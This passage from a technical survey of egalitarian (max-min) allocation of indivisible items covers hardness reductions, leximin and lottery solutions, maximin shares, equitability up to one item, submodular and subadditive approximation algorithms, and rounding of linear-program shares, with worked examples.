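Conversely, suppose that every agent reaches T. No single item is worth T, so each agent has at least two. There are 2t + k items in total, so at least t − k agents have exactly two. The best item is worth 6k − 4, so each of these agents needs both items to be worth at least 3k + 1, and only fillers are. These agents use up all the fillers. The other k agents share the 3k element items, and two element items are never enough, so each agent has three. An agent reaches T with three element items only if they are the ones in its own triple,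 so the k triples form an exact cover.

The earlier instances with six elements and three triples already satisfy the assumption. They have two fillers, worth 8 and 7, each triple is worth 6 + 5 + 4, and T = 15. In the yes-instance, agents {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} take their elements and {1, 4, 5} takes both fillers. The assumption is equivalent to 5k − 2t − 4 = 0, and other instances need padding to satisfy it. Adding three new elements with a triple of their own raises the expression by 3, and adding a second copy of any triple lowers it by 2. Neither step changes the answer, so some combination of them brings the expression to 0.

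Under lexicographic scores, an item is worth more than all lower-ranked items together, so a bundle whose best item scores 2^s is worth less than 2^(s+1). Bottleneck matching, which gives each agent one item so as to maximise the lowest score, therefore achieves at least half the optimum. With quasi-indifference, the number of items matters first and the ranking only breaks ties. The hardness proof uses 4t − k items, so that k agents get only three items each and need their three favourites.

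With a fixed number of agents, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for Borda and quasi-indifferent scores. With m goods, no agent's Borda total can exceed m(m + 1)/2, so the algorithm that lists all combinations of totals runs in polynomial time.

Agents can also take turns picking items. If m is a multiple of n and the agents always pick in the same order, at most rn − 1 items have been taken when an agent makes its r-th pick, so it gets its rn-th choice or better. Baumeister and colleagues use this to bound the ratio of the optimal egalitarian welfare to the worst-off agent's utility under Borda scores. The bound tends to 2 − 1/n as m grows and is about 1.76 for 3 agents and 30 items. Other orders can do better. Aziz and colleagues point out that some order always leads to an egalitarian optimum if the agents pick sincerely, so choosing the best order is as hard as the allocation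 problem.

### The worst item received

A different measure for rankings considers only the least preferred item that any agent receives. This measure makes sense with a quota of k items each, because without one, giving each item to whoever ranks it highest would be optimal, even if somebody got nothing. With a quota, the problem is easy for any number of agents. Once all agent-item pairs below rank R are excluded, the flow test can check whether each agent can still receive k items.

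*Maximin Envy-Free Division of Indivisible Items*, by Brams, Kilgour and Klamler, studies this measure for two people and shows that it can conflict with Borda scores. Suppose one person ranks four items 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1. The divisions ({1, 2}, {3, 4}) and ({1, 3}, {2, 4}) both have a worst rank of 3, the best possible, but the Borda totals are 7 and 5 in the first and 6 and 6 in the second.

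*Minimizing Maximum Dissatisfaction in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) considers agents who all share the same partial ranking, in which some items may be incomparable. It defines an agent's dissatisfaction as the number of items that the agent does not receive and for which it receives nothing preferable. If everyone prefers a to b and b to c, an agent with only b has a dissatisfaction of 1, because it has something preferable to c but not to a. Minimising the largest dissatisfaction takes polynomial time for two agents and is NP-hard for three or more. With numerical values, maximising egalitarian welfare is already NP-hard for two agents with identical values, because the Partition problem reduces to it.

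### Leximin

A leximin allocation maximises the smallest value first, so an algorithm that finds one also solves the egalitarian problem. Finding a leximin allocation can be much harder on a given instance. If an agent who values every item at 0 is added to any instance, every allocation has egalitarian welfare 0 and is therefore optimal, but a leximin allocation must still maximise egalitarian welfare among the original agents.

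For additive values in general, the two problems are nevertheless about equally hard. Deciding whether some allocation is at least as good in the leximin order as a given list of values is also in NP, so it reduces to the threshold question, which is NP-complete. The two problems could differ in difficulty in special cases such as the values 2 and odd c, where leximin is still open. Baumeister and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues that finding a leximin assignment of papers to referees is easy if the referees sort the papers into two classes and NP-hard if they sort them into three.

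Exact solvers usually build a leximin allocation in stages, because it is not known in advance which agent will be worst off. The solver first maximises the utility y_1 that all n agents reach. Keeping all agents at or above y_1, it then maximises the utility y_2 that at least n − 1 agents reach, then y_3 for at least n − 2 agents, and so on.

In the first worked example, with agents A, B and C and items w, x, y and z, the first stage gives y_1 = 3 and the second gives y_2 = 4. Two allocations achieve both values. One gives A, B and C utilities of 3, 4 and 5, and the other gives them 4, 4 and 3. A solver that fixed C as the worst-off agent after the first stage would have missed the 3, 4, 5 allocation. The third stage gives y_3 = 5 and selects that allocation, in which A receives x, B receives {y, z} and C receives w.

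Each stage is NP-hard. Solvers handle it by branching on who gets an item and abandoning branches that cannot beat the best allocation found so far. Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître described five leximin algorithms for constraint solvers in 2009, with item allocation as one application. When values are whole numbers, a leximin allocation can also be found with a single objective, by minimising the sum of (n + 1)^(−value) over the n agents. When values are large, the terms differ so widely in size that the sum is awkward to compute with.

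### Lotteries

For additive agents, the linear program behind the best lottery is short. Let x(i, j) be the probability that agent i receives item j, and let t be the smallest expected value. The program maximises t subject to

- the sum of v(i, j) x(i, j) over all items j being at least t for every agent i,
- the probabilities x(i, j) for each item j adding up to 1.

In the worked example, the optimum is 57/14, or about 4.07. Item x always goes to A, y to B and z to C, while w goes to A with probability 15/56, to B with 29/56 and to C with 12/56. The proof that this is optimal gives A and B weights of 5/14 each and C a weight of 4/14. The smallest expected value cannot exceed the weighted average of the three agents' expected values, and no allocation has a weighted average above 57/14. Linear programming duality guarantees that such weights always exist.

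Once the draw is over, the best lottery can leave the worst-off agent with less than the best fixed allocation would. In this lottery, B wins w just over half the time and otherwise has only 2, while the best fixed allocation guarantees everyone 3.

When values are not additive, the probability of receiving each good no longer determines an agent's expected value. For example, an agent may value either of two goods at 1 and both together also at 1. A lottery that gives the agent one good or the other with equal probability is worth 1, while a lottery that gives both or neither with equal probability is worth ½, although the agent receives each good with probability ½ in both lotteries. The linear program then needs a variable for every allocation, and there are exponentially many.

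Kawase and Sumita (2020), in *On the Max-Min Fair Stochastic Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, solve this program through its dual, which has only one variable per agent, its weight. Checking whether proposed weights are feasible means finding the allocation with the largest weighted total utility, which is a utilitarian problem. An algorithm that maximises utilitarian welfare, exactly or to within some factor, can therefore be used to find a lottery with the same guarantee. Some optimal lottery uses at most n + 1 different allocations, so the output is short.

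Lotteries thus inherit what is known about utilitarian welfare:

- The problem takes polynomial time for gross substitutes, a class of valuations in which raising the prices of some items never makes an agent give up an item whose price has not changed. It includes additive and matroid-rank valuations.
- For valuations with diminishing returns, a factor of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, is achievable, and no smaller factor is possible unless P = NP, even when all agents have the same valuation.
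- The problem is NP-hard for two identical agents whose values are additive up to a cap.

The proof of the last result is a reduction from Partition, with the numbers as items and half their total as the cap. An agent's value never exceeds the cap, so both agents can have an expected value equal to the cap only if every allocation in the lottery gives each exactly half the total.

When values are additive, also requiring that no agent prefer another's place in the lottery adds only linear constraints. Kawase and Sumita prove that this requirement makes the problem NP-hard if each agent can use only sets of items that belong to its own matroid, but that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if all agents share one matroid.

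### Values as shares of a total

Dividing each agent's values by its value for the whole set of items removes the effect of scale, so an agent gains nothing by doubling every value it reports. In the worked example, a value of 3 is 3/8 of the total for A and for B, but only 3/9 for C. Of the four allocations that give everyone at least 3, maximising the smallest of these fractions selects the one in which C gets more than 3, which is also the leximin allocation.

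Normalising is the same as giving each agent its own threshold, T times its total value. Algorithms that work out each agent's needs separately still work. For 0/1 values, an agent who likes d items needs T × d of them, rounded up, and the flow test is unchanged. The counting method of Vu and colleagues for the values 1 and c, or 2 and odd c, also works with separate thresholds.

Normalising does not make the hard cases easy either. In the exact cover reduction with the values 0, 1 and 3, each agent values three element items at 1 and all t − k fillers at 3, so every agent's values have the same total. The instances are already normalised, so the lower bound of 3/2 on the approximation factor still holds.

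### Maximin shares

An agent's maximin share is the most the agent could secure by dividing the items into n bundles and then receiving the worst one. It equals the egalitarian optimum that would result if all n agents had that agent's values, so computing it is NP-hard, but there is a PTAS.

Giving everyone their maximin share is a different goal from maximising egalitarian welfare, as this example shows:

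| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 28 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The smallest value is 0 unless A gets item 1. B then needs both items 2 and 3 to have 2, which leaves C with item 4, also worth 2. This allocation maximises egalitarian welfare, but C has only a fifth of its maximin share. Giving item 3 to C instead leaves A, B and C with 30, 1 and 12, so everyone has at least their maximin share, but egalitarian welfare falls from 2 to 1. Every row adds up to 30, so normalising would not remove the conflict.

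An allocation giving everyone their maximin share does not always exist, even with few agents, so Rothe and co-authors look for the largest fraction c such that everyone can receive c times their share. They give a PTAS for this fraction when the number of agents is fixed. The problem is tractable for approval, Borda and lexicographic scores. Rothe and co-authors use "max-min fair" for allocations that give everyone their full share, while Kawase and Sumita use it for allocations with the highest egalitarian welfare.

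*On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations* (2016) proves that no algorithm that uses only the rankings, however long it runs, can guarantee everyone more than 1/H_n of their share, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Since 1/H_n tends to zero as n grows, rankings alone cannot guarantee a constant fraction.

For the proof, suppose that all agents rank the items identically, and number the agents by the best item each receives, so that agent i's best item is ranked i-th or lower. Agent i may value the top i − 1 items highly and all others equally at a small amount. Its maximin share is then worth about m/(n − i + 1) small items, because each valuable item can go in its own bundle and the rest can be divided among the other n − i + 1 bundles. Agent i has received only small items, so it needs about αm/(n − i + 1) of them to get a fraction α of its share. Over all agents this adds up to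 about αmH_n, which cannot exceed m, so α is at most about 1/H_n, or 0.34 for ten agents.

### Equitability up to one item

An egalitarian optimum may still leave large differences between the agents. An allocation of goods is equitable up to one item if, for any two agents, removing some item from the richer agent's bundle would leave that agent no better off than the other.

When all items are goods, some allocation that reaches the egalitarian optimum T always meets this requirement, and finding one is exactly as hard as finding any optimal allocation. A simple procedure converts any optimal allocation into one that meets the requirement. While some agent would still have more than T after losing an item it values, the procedure moves that item to an agent who has exactly T. Nobody falls below T. Each move either raises the recipient above T permanently or leaves it at T with one more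 item. The number of agents at T can fall at most n − 1 times, and at most m items can move between two such falls, so the procedure stops after at most nm moves. Every agent above T would then drop to T or less by losing any item it values, so the allocation is equitable up to one item.

With chores, the agent with the larger burden drops one of its own chores before the comparison, and the requirement can greatly increase the largest burden. Suppose chores x and y are each a burden of 1 to A and 100 to B, while z is a burden of 100 to A and 0 to B. The best allocation gives x and y to A and z to B, so the largest burden is 2. It is not equitable up to one item, because A would still have a burden of 1 after dropping a chore, while B's burden is 0. Every other allocation has a largest burden of at least 100, and replacing 100 with a larger number makes the increase arbitrarily large.

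It can also be hard to tell whether any optimal allocation meets the requirement, even if the optimal value is obvious. Take a 3-Partition instance with 3r numbers that add up to rS, and suppose there are r ordinary agents and one special agent. Each number becomes a chore whose burden is that number for an ordinary agent and 3S for the special one. Two further chores each have a burden of S for the special agent and 3S for the others. In every optimal allocation, the special agent takes these two chores and has the largest burden, 2S, while the ordinary agents share the rest. After dropping one chore, the special agent still has a burden of S, so the allocation is equitable up to one item only if every ordinary agent has a burden of at least S. Their burdens add up to rS, so each must have exactly S, which is possible only if the 3-Partition instance has a solution. Deciding whether some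 optimal allocation of chores is equitable up to one item is therefore strongly NP-hard.

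## Items whose values depend on one another

A second umbrella adds less value than the first, but an additive valuation counts both in full. When an item's value depends on what else the agent holds, one number per agent and item is not enough to describe an instance. The complexity then depends on which valuations the problem allows and how the algorithm receives them.

### Input formats

The time allowed to a polynomial-time algorithm grows with the length of its input, so a longer description of the same valuations can make a hard problem easy. The most direct format, the bundle list, contains every bundle with a nonzero value, together with that value. Even for an additive agent, the list can have 2^m − 1 entries for m items.

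With complete lists of this kind, the threshold question takes polynomial time. An algorithm can go through the agents one at a time and record, for every set of items, whether the agents so far can all reach T with that set. To add an agent, it tries every way to split each set between the new agent and the earlier ones. Each item is with the new agent, with the earlier ones or outside the set, so there are 3^m splits per agent. Each list has 2^m entries, so this is less than the square of its length. Even Partition can be solved in polynomial time in this format, although 30 numbers still need about 2 × 10^14 splits per agent.

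Three other formats keep the description short:

- The d-additive form (usually written k-additive) gives a coefficient to each set of at most d items. A bundle is worth the sum of the coefficients of all the sets it contains, so 1-additive means additive. In an example from Endriss, an agent values four goods at 5, 23, 10 and 1 and adds these up, except that the complete set is worth 100. The 4-additive form needs only these four numbers and a coefficient of 61 for the complete set.
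- A straight-line program is a list of "and", "or" and "not" operations. It takes one bit per item, which shows whether the item is in the bundle, and computes the binary digits of the bundle's value. Every valuation that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has such a program of polynomial length.
- An algorithm may also have no description at all and ask questions instead. A value query returns the value of one bundle. A demand query sets a price for each item and returns a bundle with the largest value minus price. Demand queries are at least as powerful, because an algorithm can use them to work out the value of any bundle.

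Proofs that limit what algorithms can do with value queries need not assume that P ≠ NP. Suppose two agents divide an even number of items, and each values a bundle at 1 if it contains more than half of the items and at 0 if it contains fewer than half. Bundles with exactly half the items are worth 0, except for one secret bundle and its complement, which are worth 1. Both agents can get 1 only if one takes the secret bundle and the other takes the rest. Each value query on half of the items rules out at most two bundles, and with 30 items there are about 155 million bundles of 15.

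### Bundle lists allow no approximation factor

With additive valuations, the best known lower bound on the approximation factor is 2. With bundle lists, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any finite factor unless P = NP. The proof reduces from exact cover by 3-sets. An instance with 3k elements becomes an allocation problem with one item for each element and k agents. Every agent has the same list, which assigns value 1 to each triple in the instance, so a bundle is worth 1 if it contains a listed triple and 0 otherwise. The optimal egalitarian welfare is therefore 1 if an exact cover exists and 0 if not, and an algorithm with any finite approximation factor would distinguish the two cases.

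If k of the triples form an exact cover, each agent can take one of them, and everyone gets value 1. If everyone gets value 1, each of the k agents holds a listed triple. These triples are disjoint and together contain all 3k elements, so they form an exact cover. The egalitarian optimum is therefore 1 if there is an exact cover and 0 otherwise. An approximation algorithm with any finite factor, even one that grows with the number of agents, would return an allocation worth more than 0 exactly when an exact cover exists.

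In the earlier yes-instance, with the triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5}, two agents share six items. One takes {1, 2, 3} and the other takes {4, 5, 6}. In the no-instance, every two triples overlap, so at least one agent gets value 0. The reduction needs no filler items, because every agent accepts every triple and the reduction does not need one agent per triple.

Under the strict definition of a bundle list, an unlisted bundle is worth 0 even if it contains a listed one. The proof still works, because k agents who each need at least three of the 3k items must each get exactly three.

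In *Complexity and Approximability of Social Welfare Optimization in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) state this limit for both egalitarian and Nash welfare, even when all values are 0 or 1. They credit the reduction behind it to a reviewer of a 2010 paper by Magnus Roos and Jörg Rothe. The 2010 paper had proved the threshold question NP-complete for bundle lists and for the k-additive form.

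### Coefficients and programs

The same reduction works in the 3-additive form if each triple of the instance has a coefficient of 1 and every other set has a coefficient of 0. A bundle is then worth the number of triples it contains, and the optimum is again 1 if an exact cover exists and 0 otherwise.

If agents may differ, coefficients on pairs of items (the 2-additive form) are enough to rule out every approximation factor unless P = NP. The reduction is from 3-dimensional matching with groups X, Y and Z of k elements each. It creates one agent for each element of X and one item for each element of Y and Z, and agent x gives a coefficient of 1 to the pair {y, z} whenever (x, y, z) is a triple. There are 2k items, so all k agents can have at least 1 only if each holds one such pair, and these pairs solve the matching instance. With pairs and identical agents, deciding whether everyone can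 get more than 0 is an ordinary matching problem.

When values are given by programs, Nguyen and colleagues reduce from the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible. The reduction uses two agents and two items for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". A bundle with exactly one item from each pair represents an assignment, and the first agent values it at the number of clauses the assignment satisfies. The first agent values all other bundles at 0. The second agent values every bundle at the total number of clauses, so egalitarian welfare equals the first agent's value. Johan Håstad's limit for the clause problem therefore carries over, so no polynomial-time algorithm has an approximation factor below 8/7 unless P = NP.

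A small change to the reduction rules out every approximation factor, unless P = NP. Let the first agent's value be 1 if its assignment satisfies all clauses and 0 otherwise. The program that computes this value only has to evaluate the formula, and the optimum is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise.

The problem is comparatively easy for two agents with bundle lists, because an algorithm can check every pair of bundles, one from each list, for overlap. For any fixed number of agents, the number of combinations is a fixed power of the length of the lists.

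A harder question is whether the optimum is exactly T. Answering yes requires showing that some allocation reaches T and that none exceeds it. Problems that combine a yes-answer and a no-answer in this way form the class DP. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the question is DP-complete for Nash welfare, both with bundle lists and with the k-additive form for k ≥ 3.

### Diminishing returns and subadditivity

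In all these reductions, a bundle has no value until it is complete. Approximation becomes possible if items never complement each other in this way. From here on, valuations also give the empty bundle value 0 and are monotone, meaning that adding items never lowers a bundle's value.

Submodular valuations have diminishing returns, like the matroid-rank valuations for which Yankee Swap finds an optimum, but an item can add any amount, not only 0 or 1. *The Submodular Santa Claus Problem* (Bamas, Morell and Rohwedder, 2024) gives the example of a child who values an apple less when they also have a donut. If the apple is worth 3, the donut 4 and both together 5, the apple adds only 1 for a child who already has the donut.

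A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their values. Suppose an agent needs three boxes, must fetch any it lacks in a van that carries two, and values boxes by the number of trips they save. One box saves one of the two trips, a second saves none, and a third saves the other. One, two and three boxes are therefore worth 1, 1 and 2. This valuation is subadditive but not submodular, because a box adds nothing to a bundle of one but adds 1 to a bundle of two.

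Under an XOS valuation, a bundle is worth the largest of several additive totals. For example, an agent has an XOS valuation if it can carry out only one of several projects and values items by their use in the best one. The four classes are nested: additive valuations are the narrowest, followed by submodular and then XOS valuations, and subadditive ones are the widest. Lower bounds for one class therefore also hold for the wider classes, as long as the algorithms have the same information.

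### The first guarantees

When valuations are subadditive, meaning a bundle is worth at most the sum of its items' values, a bottleneck matching achieves at least 1/(m − n + 1) of the optimal egalitarian welfare for m items and n agents. This matching gives each agent one item and maximises the smallest value any agent receives. If the optimum is above 0, every agent holds at least one item in an optimal allocation, so nobody holds more than m − n + 1. Each agent's bundle therefore contains an item worth at least 1/(m − n + 1) of the optimum to that agent, and the matching does at least as well as giving each agent that item. Daniel Golovin gave this factor for submodular valuations in 2005.

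In 2007 Subhash Khot and Ashok Ponnuswami found an algorithm for subadditive valuations with an approximation factor of 2n − 1, which does not depend on the number of items. The factor is easy to explain when no item is worth as much as T/(2n − 1) to anyone. Items go into a bag one at a time until some agent values the bag at T/(2n − 1) or more. That agent takes the bag, and the process repeats with the remaining items and agents. To everyone who remains, the bag was worth less than T/(2n − 1) before the last item was added, and therefore less than 2T/(2n − 1) afterwards. The n − 1 bags given out before the last agent's turn are therefore worth less than (2n − 2)T/(2n − 1) to that agent in total. Since the last agent values the whole set at T or more, the remaining items are worth at least T/(2n − 1) to that agent. Larger items need separate treatment, because a single one can make a bag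 far too valuable to the remaining agents.

*Approximating Submodular Functions Everywhere* (Goemans, Harvey and colleagues, 2009) approximates submodular valuations using additive ones. Its algorithm makes polynomially many value queries to find a number c_j for each item j, such that the square root of the sum of these numbers over a bundle never exceeds the bundle's value and is too low by a factor of at most about √m log m. Maximising the smallest square root is the same as maximising the smallest sum, which is an additive problem, and a factor r for the additive problem becomes √r after taking the root. With the additive algorithm available at the time, this gave a factor of about √m × n^(1/4), up to logarithms, which is better than 2n − 1 if there are fewer than about n^(3/2) items.

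Two simple valuations show why this method loses a factor of about √m. If every item adds 1, a bundle of s items is worth s, but with c_j = 1 the estimate is √s. For the whole set, this is too low by a factor of √m. If every non-empty bundle is worth 1, the c_j can average at most 1/m, so the estimate for some item is at most 1/√m. Goemans and colleagues prove that no method with polynomially many value queries can estimate all submodular valuations with a factor much below √m.

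Bamas and colleagues avoid the conversion with an algorithm that achieves a factor of m^ε in polynomial time for any fixed ε > 0, matching the best polynomial-time algorithm for additive values. It improves an allocation through exchanges in which an agent gives up one valuable item for many less valuable ones. The holders of those items may then need compensation, which can require further exchanges, and the algorithm follows these for a fixed number of levels. A factor of m^ε needs about 1/ε levels, and the exponent of m in the running time is proportional to the number of levels. With about log m / log log m levels, the factor falls to a power of log m, but the running time is no longer polynomial.

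Étienne Bamas, Paritosh Garg and Lars Rohwedder achieved a far better factor, of order log log m, for the case where all agents share one submodular valuation and differ only in which items they can use.

### The same submodular valuation for everyone

When all agents have the same submodular valuation, a greedy algorithm achieves a constant-factor approximation. The earliest constant was about 4.7, and later work reduced it to 3 and then 2.7. Boehmer (2026), in *Submodular Max-Min Allocation under Identical Valuations*, reduced it to 2.5.

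The proof for a factor of 3 is short. Binary search can find the optimum, OPT. An agent who values an item at OPT/3 or more can take it and leave, so we can assume that every item is worth less than OPT/3 to each remaining agent. The algorithm gives each agent one of the n most valuable items. It then repeatedly makes the assignment that increases an agent's value the most, considering only agents still below OPT/3.

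Suppose some agent q ends below OPT/3. Every other agent stopped receiving items on reaching OPT/3, and the last item added less than OPT/3, so nobody has more than 2/3 of OPT. When an item went to another agent p, the algorithm chose p over q. Since q's bundle has only grown since then, the item would now add no more to q's bundle than it added to p's. The gains from adding each of the other agents' items separately to q's bundle therefore total at most (n − 1) × 2/3 × OPT.

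An optimal allocation divides the items into n bundles, so for at least one of them the additions come to less than 2/3 of OPT. All agents have the same valuation, so that bundle is worth at least OPT to q. Agent q must therefore have more than OPT/3, which contradicts the assumption. To reach a factor of 2.5, Boehmer raises the cut-off to 2/5 of OPT and bounds the average value of the other agents more tightly.

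The lower bound for identical agents is e/(e − 1), the same as for lotteries. Khot, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which every agent can get a value of 1 from those in which the average value is at most about 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, under any allocation. The minimum value cannot exceed the average, so the same bound holds for egalitarian welfare.

### Small items and cycle cancelling

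In November 2025, Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues showed in *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* that agents with different submodular valuations can all get close to 1 − 1/e of the optimum if each item is worth little compared with that optimum. They first find a fractional allocation, in which agents hold shares of items, and then turn it into an allocation of whole items.

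The value of a fractional bundle is its expected value if the agent receives each item independently with a probability equal to its share. For the child with the apple and the donut, shares of x and y are worth

3x + 4y − 2xy,

which is 3 when both shares are one half. An earlier algorithm finds shares that give everyone nearly (1 − 1/e) × OPT. It raises the shares gradually over one unit of time. At every moment, moving towards the optimal allocation would raise each agent's value at a rate of at least OPT minus that value, and a linear program finds a direction at least as good for all agents at once. The gap to OPT therefore shrinks by a factor of e.

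To make the items whole, the algorithm draws an edge between an agent and an item whenever the agent's share of the item is strictly between 0 and 1. As long as the edges contain a cycle, it shifts shares around the cycle so that no agent loses value and some share becomes 0 or 1. Suppose the child, A, and a second agent, B, each hold half of the apple and half of the donut. B's valuation is additive, with 2 for the apple and 4 for the donut, so both agents have a value of 3.

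At A's current shares, the apple is worth 3 − 2y = 2 per unit and the donut 4 − 2x = 3. If A receives t more of the apple and gives up s of the donut, A's value changes by exactly

2t − 3s + 2ts.

The term 2ts is never negative. It reflects diminishing returns, since the apple is worth more to A after A has given up some of the donut. If A receives t = 1/2 of the apple for s = 1/3 of the donut, the other two terms cancel and A gains 1/3. B also gains 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 1/2 = 1/3. A now has the whole apple, which removes the cycle.

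A suitable direction exists for a cycle of any length. It can be found by changing the shares of one item, then choosing the change in the next item so that the agent between them breaks even at the current values per unit, and continuing around the cycle. By this estimate, only the last agent can gain or lose. If that agent would lose, reversing all the changes makes it gain, and the others still break even. Because of diminishing returns, each agent's true change in value is at least the estimate in both directions.

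Once no cycles are left, the edges form trees. The algorithm picks any agent as the root of each tree and gives every item that is still divided to the agent directly above it. Each agent has at most one item above it in the tree, so it loses at most that item and may gain those below. Everyone therefore ends with at least

(1 − 1/e − ε) × OPT − (the largest value of a single item to any agent).

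In the example, B holds 5/6 of the donut. With B as the root, A keeps the apple, worth 3, and B gets the donut, worth 4. With A as the root, A gets both items and B gets nothing, which the guarantee permits because B has lost only one item. The guarantee is strong only when each item is worth little compared with the optimum. If no item is worth more than 1 per cent of the optimum, everyone is guaranteed about 62 per cent of it.

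Assigning each item at random according to the shares would be simpler, but some agents could receive too little by chance, so the permitted item size would have to shrink as the number of agents grows. With cycle cancelling, the permitted size does not depend on the number of agents.

With a fixed number of agents, large items do not weaken the guarantee either. For each agent, the algorithm tries every set of at most about 1/ε items that the agent might hold in an optimal allocation, so that each further item adds at most ε × OPT. There are m^O(n/ε) combinations, which is polynomial because n is fixed. Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen had already achieved the same factor by random assignment.

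### Subadditive valuations after Khot and Ponnuswami

The factor of 2n − 1 for subadditive valuations remained the best of its kind until November 2026, when Chen, Feng and colleagues reduced it to the order of √n in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*. Their algorithm is randomised and uses demand queries. For submodular valuations, a simpler version needs only value queries.

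The algorithm starts from a solution of the configuration linear program, which gives each agent a mixture of whole bundles worth at least T. If one item in a bundle is worth about T/√n or more to the agent, that item can replace the bundle. A random matching assigns these large items, and the remaining agents share what is left of their bundles. The matching may take items that also belong to other agents' bundles of small items. The shares of an item add up to at most 1, so if the matching takes it with probability b, bundles of small items can have a total share of at most 1 − b in it. The probabilities b add up to at most n over all items, because each agent takes at most one large item. Together, these limits keep the total loss from bundles of small items low enough for every agent to reach T/√n, up to a constant factor.

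The constant is large because Chen and colleagues did not try to reduce it. For submodular valuations, their proof gives a factor of about 768√n, which is smaller than 2n − 1 only when there are more than about 147,000 agents.

They also prove that an approximation factor of √n is almost the best possible for subadditive valuations, however much the algorithm computes between queries. The hard instances have R rows of L items. Each row has L − 1 agents of its own who want any one item from it, so at most one item per row is left for the last agent. That agent has an XOS valuation, equal to the larger of the largest fraction it holds of any single row and a constant, say 1/2, times the fraction it holds of a secret set with one item from each row. The secret set is therefore worth 1/2 to the agent, while most other choices of one item per row are worth about 1/L.

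A query reveals something about the secret set only if it involves a bundle with far more secret items than expected by chance. If R is a large enough multiple of L ln n, an algorithm that makes polynomially many value and demand queries almost never finds such a bundle. The number of agents is about R × L, so L is of the order of √(n/ln n), and no algorithm with polynomially many queries achieves an approximation factor of lower order.

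With value queries alone, the best achievable approximation factor for XOS valuations is much higher. Barman, Bhaskar, Krishna and Sundaram proved that achieving a factor of n^(1−ε) requires exponentially many queries for any fixed ε > 0, and gave an algorithm with a factor of order n. If all agents have the same subadditive valuation, Barman and Sundaram achieve a factor of 40 with demand queries.

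| Valuations | Queries | Best factor | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular | value | m^ε (Bamas and colleagues) or order √n (Chen and colleagues) | 2 |
| Submodular, fixed number of agents | value | just above e/(e − 1) (Chekuri and colleagues) | e/(e − 1) |
| Submodular, identical agents | value | 5/2 (Boehmer) | e/(e − 1) |
| Subadditive | value | order n | order n^(1−ε) |
| Subadditive | demand | order √n (Chen and colleagues) | order √(n/ln n) |

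The lower bounds for submodular valuations, both in general and for identical agents, assume P ≠ NP, while the other three are proved by counting queries. For a fixed number of agents, the bound approaches e/(e − 1) as that number grows. The bound of 2 for submodular valuations already holds for additive ones, and no stronger one is known. The factor m^ε is better than √n when m is at most a fixed power of n, because ε can be as small as desired.

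## Approximate solutions when agents value the same item differently

When values are additive but otherwise unrestricted, the reduction from 3-dimensional matching rules out every approximation factor below 2 unless P = NP. Nobody has raised this bound since 2005, and the factors that polynomial-time algorithms achieve still grow with the size of the instance. Most of these algorithms first solve a linear program in which agents can share items, then round the solution so that each item goes to a single agent. Most of the loss comes from items that are each valuable enough to satisfy an agent.

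### Splitting items and rounding the shares

The assignment linear program is the program for the best lottery, with each agent's probability of receiving an item read as a share of that item. Every allocation of whole items is a feasible solution, so the program's optimum is never below the egalitarian optimum. In the worked example with agents A, B and C, the program's optimum is 57/14, or about 4.07, while the egalitarian optimum with whole items is 3.

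Turning shares into whole items loses little value if few items are split. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi (2023), in *Efficient Almost-Egalitarian Allocation of Goods and Bads*, keep the number of split items small by solving a second linear program, which maximises the total value while giving every agent at least its value in the first solution. They use the simplex method, which returns a corner solution, meaning one that is not the average of two other solutions.

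In a corner solution of the second program, the graph that joins each agent to every item of which it holds a share has no cycles. If it had one, we could shift shares around the cycle in either direction, as in cycle cancelling, without changing the value that any agent on it except one receives. If the last agent gained in one direction, the total value would rise, so the solution would not be optimal. If the last agent's value did not change either, the solution would be the average of the two shifted ones, so it would not be a corner.

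A graph without cycles has fewer edges than points, so this one has at most n + m − 1 edges. Each item has at least one edge, which leaves at most n − 1 extra edges, so at most n − 1 items are split. In the worked example, x, y and z go whole to A, B and C, and all three agents share w, which makes 6 = 3 + 4 − 1 edges.

The rounding then removes one leaf at a time, a leaf being a point with only one edge left:

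- If the leaf is an item, its one remaining holder keeps all of it.
- If the leaf is an agent, it passes its share of its one remaining item to another holder, if there is one, and leaves with what it has.

An agent's shares never shrink before it leaves, and on leaving it gives up a share of only one item. Every agent therefore ends with at least

(optimum of the linear program) − (the agent's value for its most valuable item).

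In the example, A and C give their shares of w to B and end up with a value of 3 each. B gets w and y, which are worth 6 to B, so the allocation is an egalitarian optimum.

Bezáková and Dani proved this guarantee for goods in 2005 by adapting the scheduling algorithm of Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi simplified the rounding and extended it to mixtures of goods and chores. An agent who leaves the rounding procedure with a share of a chore takes the whole chore, so each agent loses at most one good or gains at most one chore. Their allocation is also efficient, meaning that no other allocation, even one that splits items, is better for some agent and worse for none.

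### When one item is too valuable

If no item is worth more than a tenth of the optimum, every agent is guaranteed at least 90 per cent of the optimum. With very valuable items, the guarantee can be useless. Suppose that 100 agents all value one item at 100, and that for every agent except the first there is also a small item worth 1 to that agent and nothing to anyone else. The optimum is 1, and reaching it requires giving the valuable item to the first agent. The linear program gives the first agent 1.99 per cent of this item and each of the others 0.99 per cent, so everyone has 1.99. The rounding then gives the whole item to one of the 100 agents, and the first agent gets nothing unless chosen. The guarantee allows this because 1.99 − 100 is negative.

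Lowering every value above T to T does not change whether everyone can reach T, but an agent with shares worth T may still lose an item worth T in the rounding and end up with nothing. The rounding therefore has no finite approximation factor for goods. With chores, a chore that costs an agent more than T cannot go to that agent, so the program can exclude the pair. One extra chore then raises a burden of T to at most 2T, which gives the same rounding a factor of 2.

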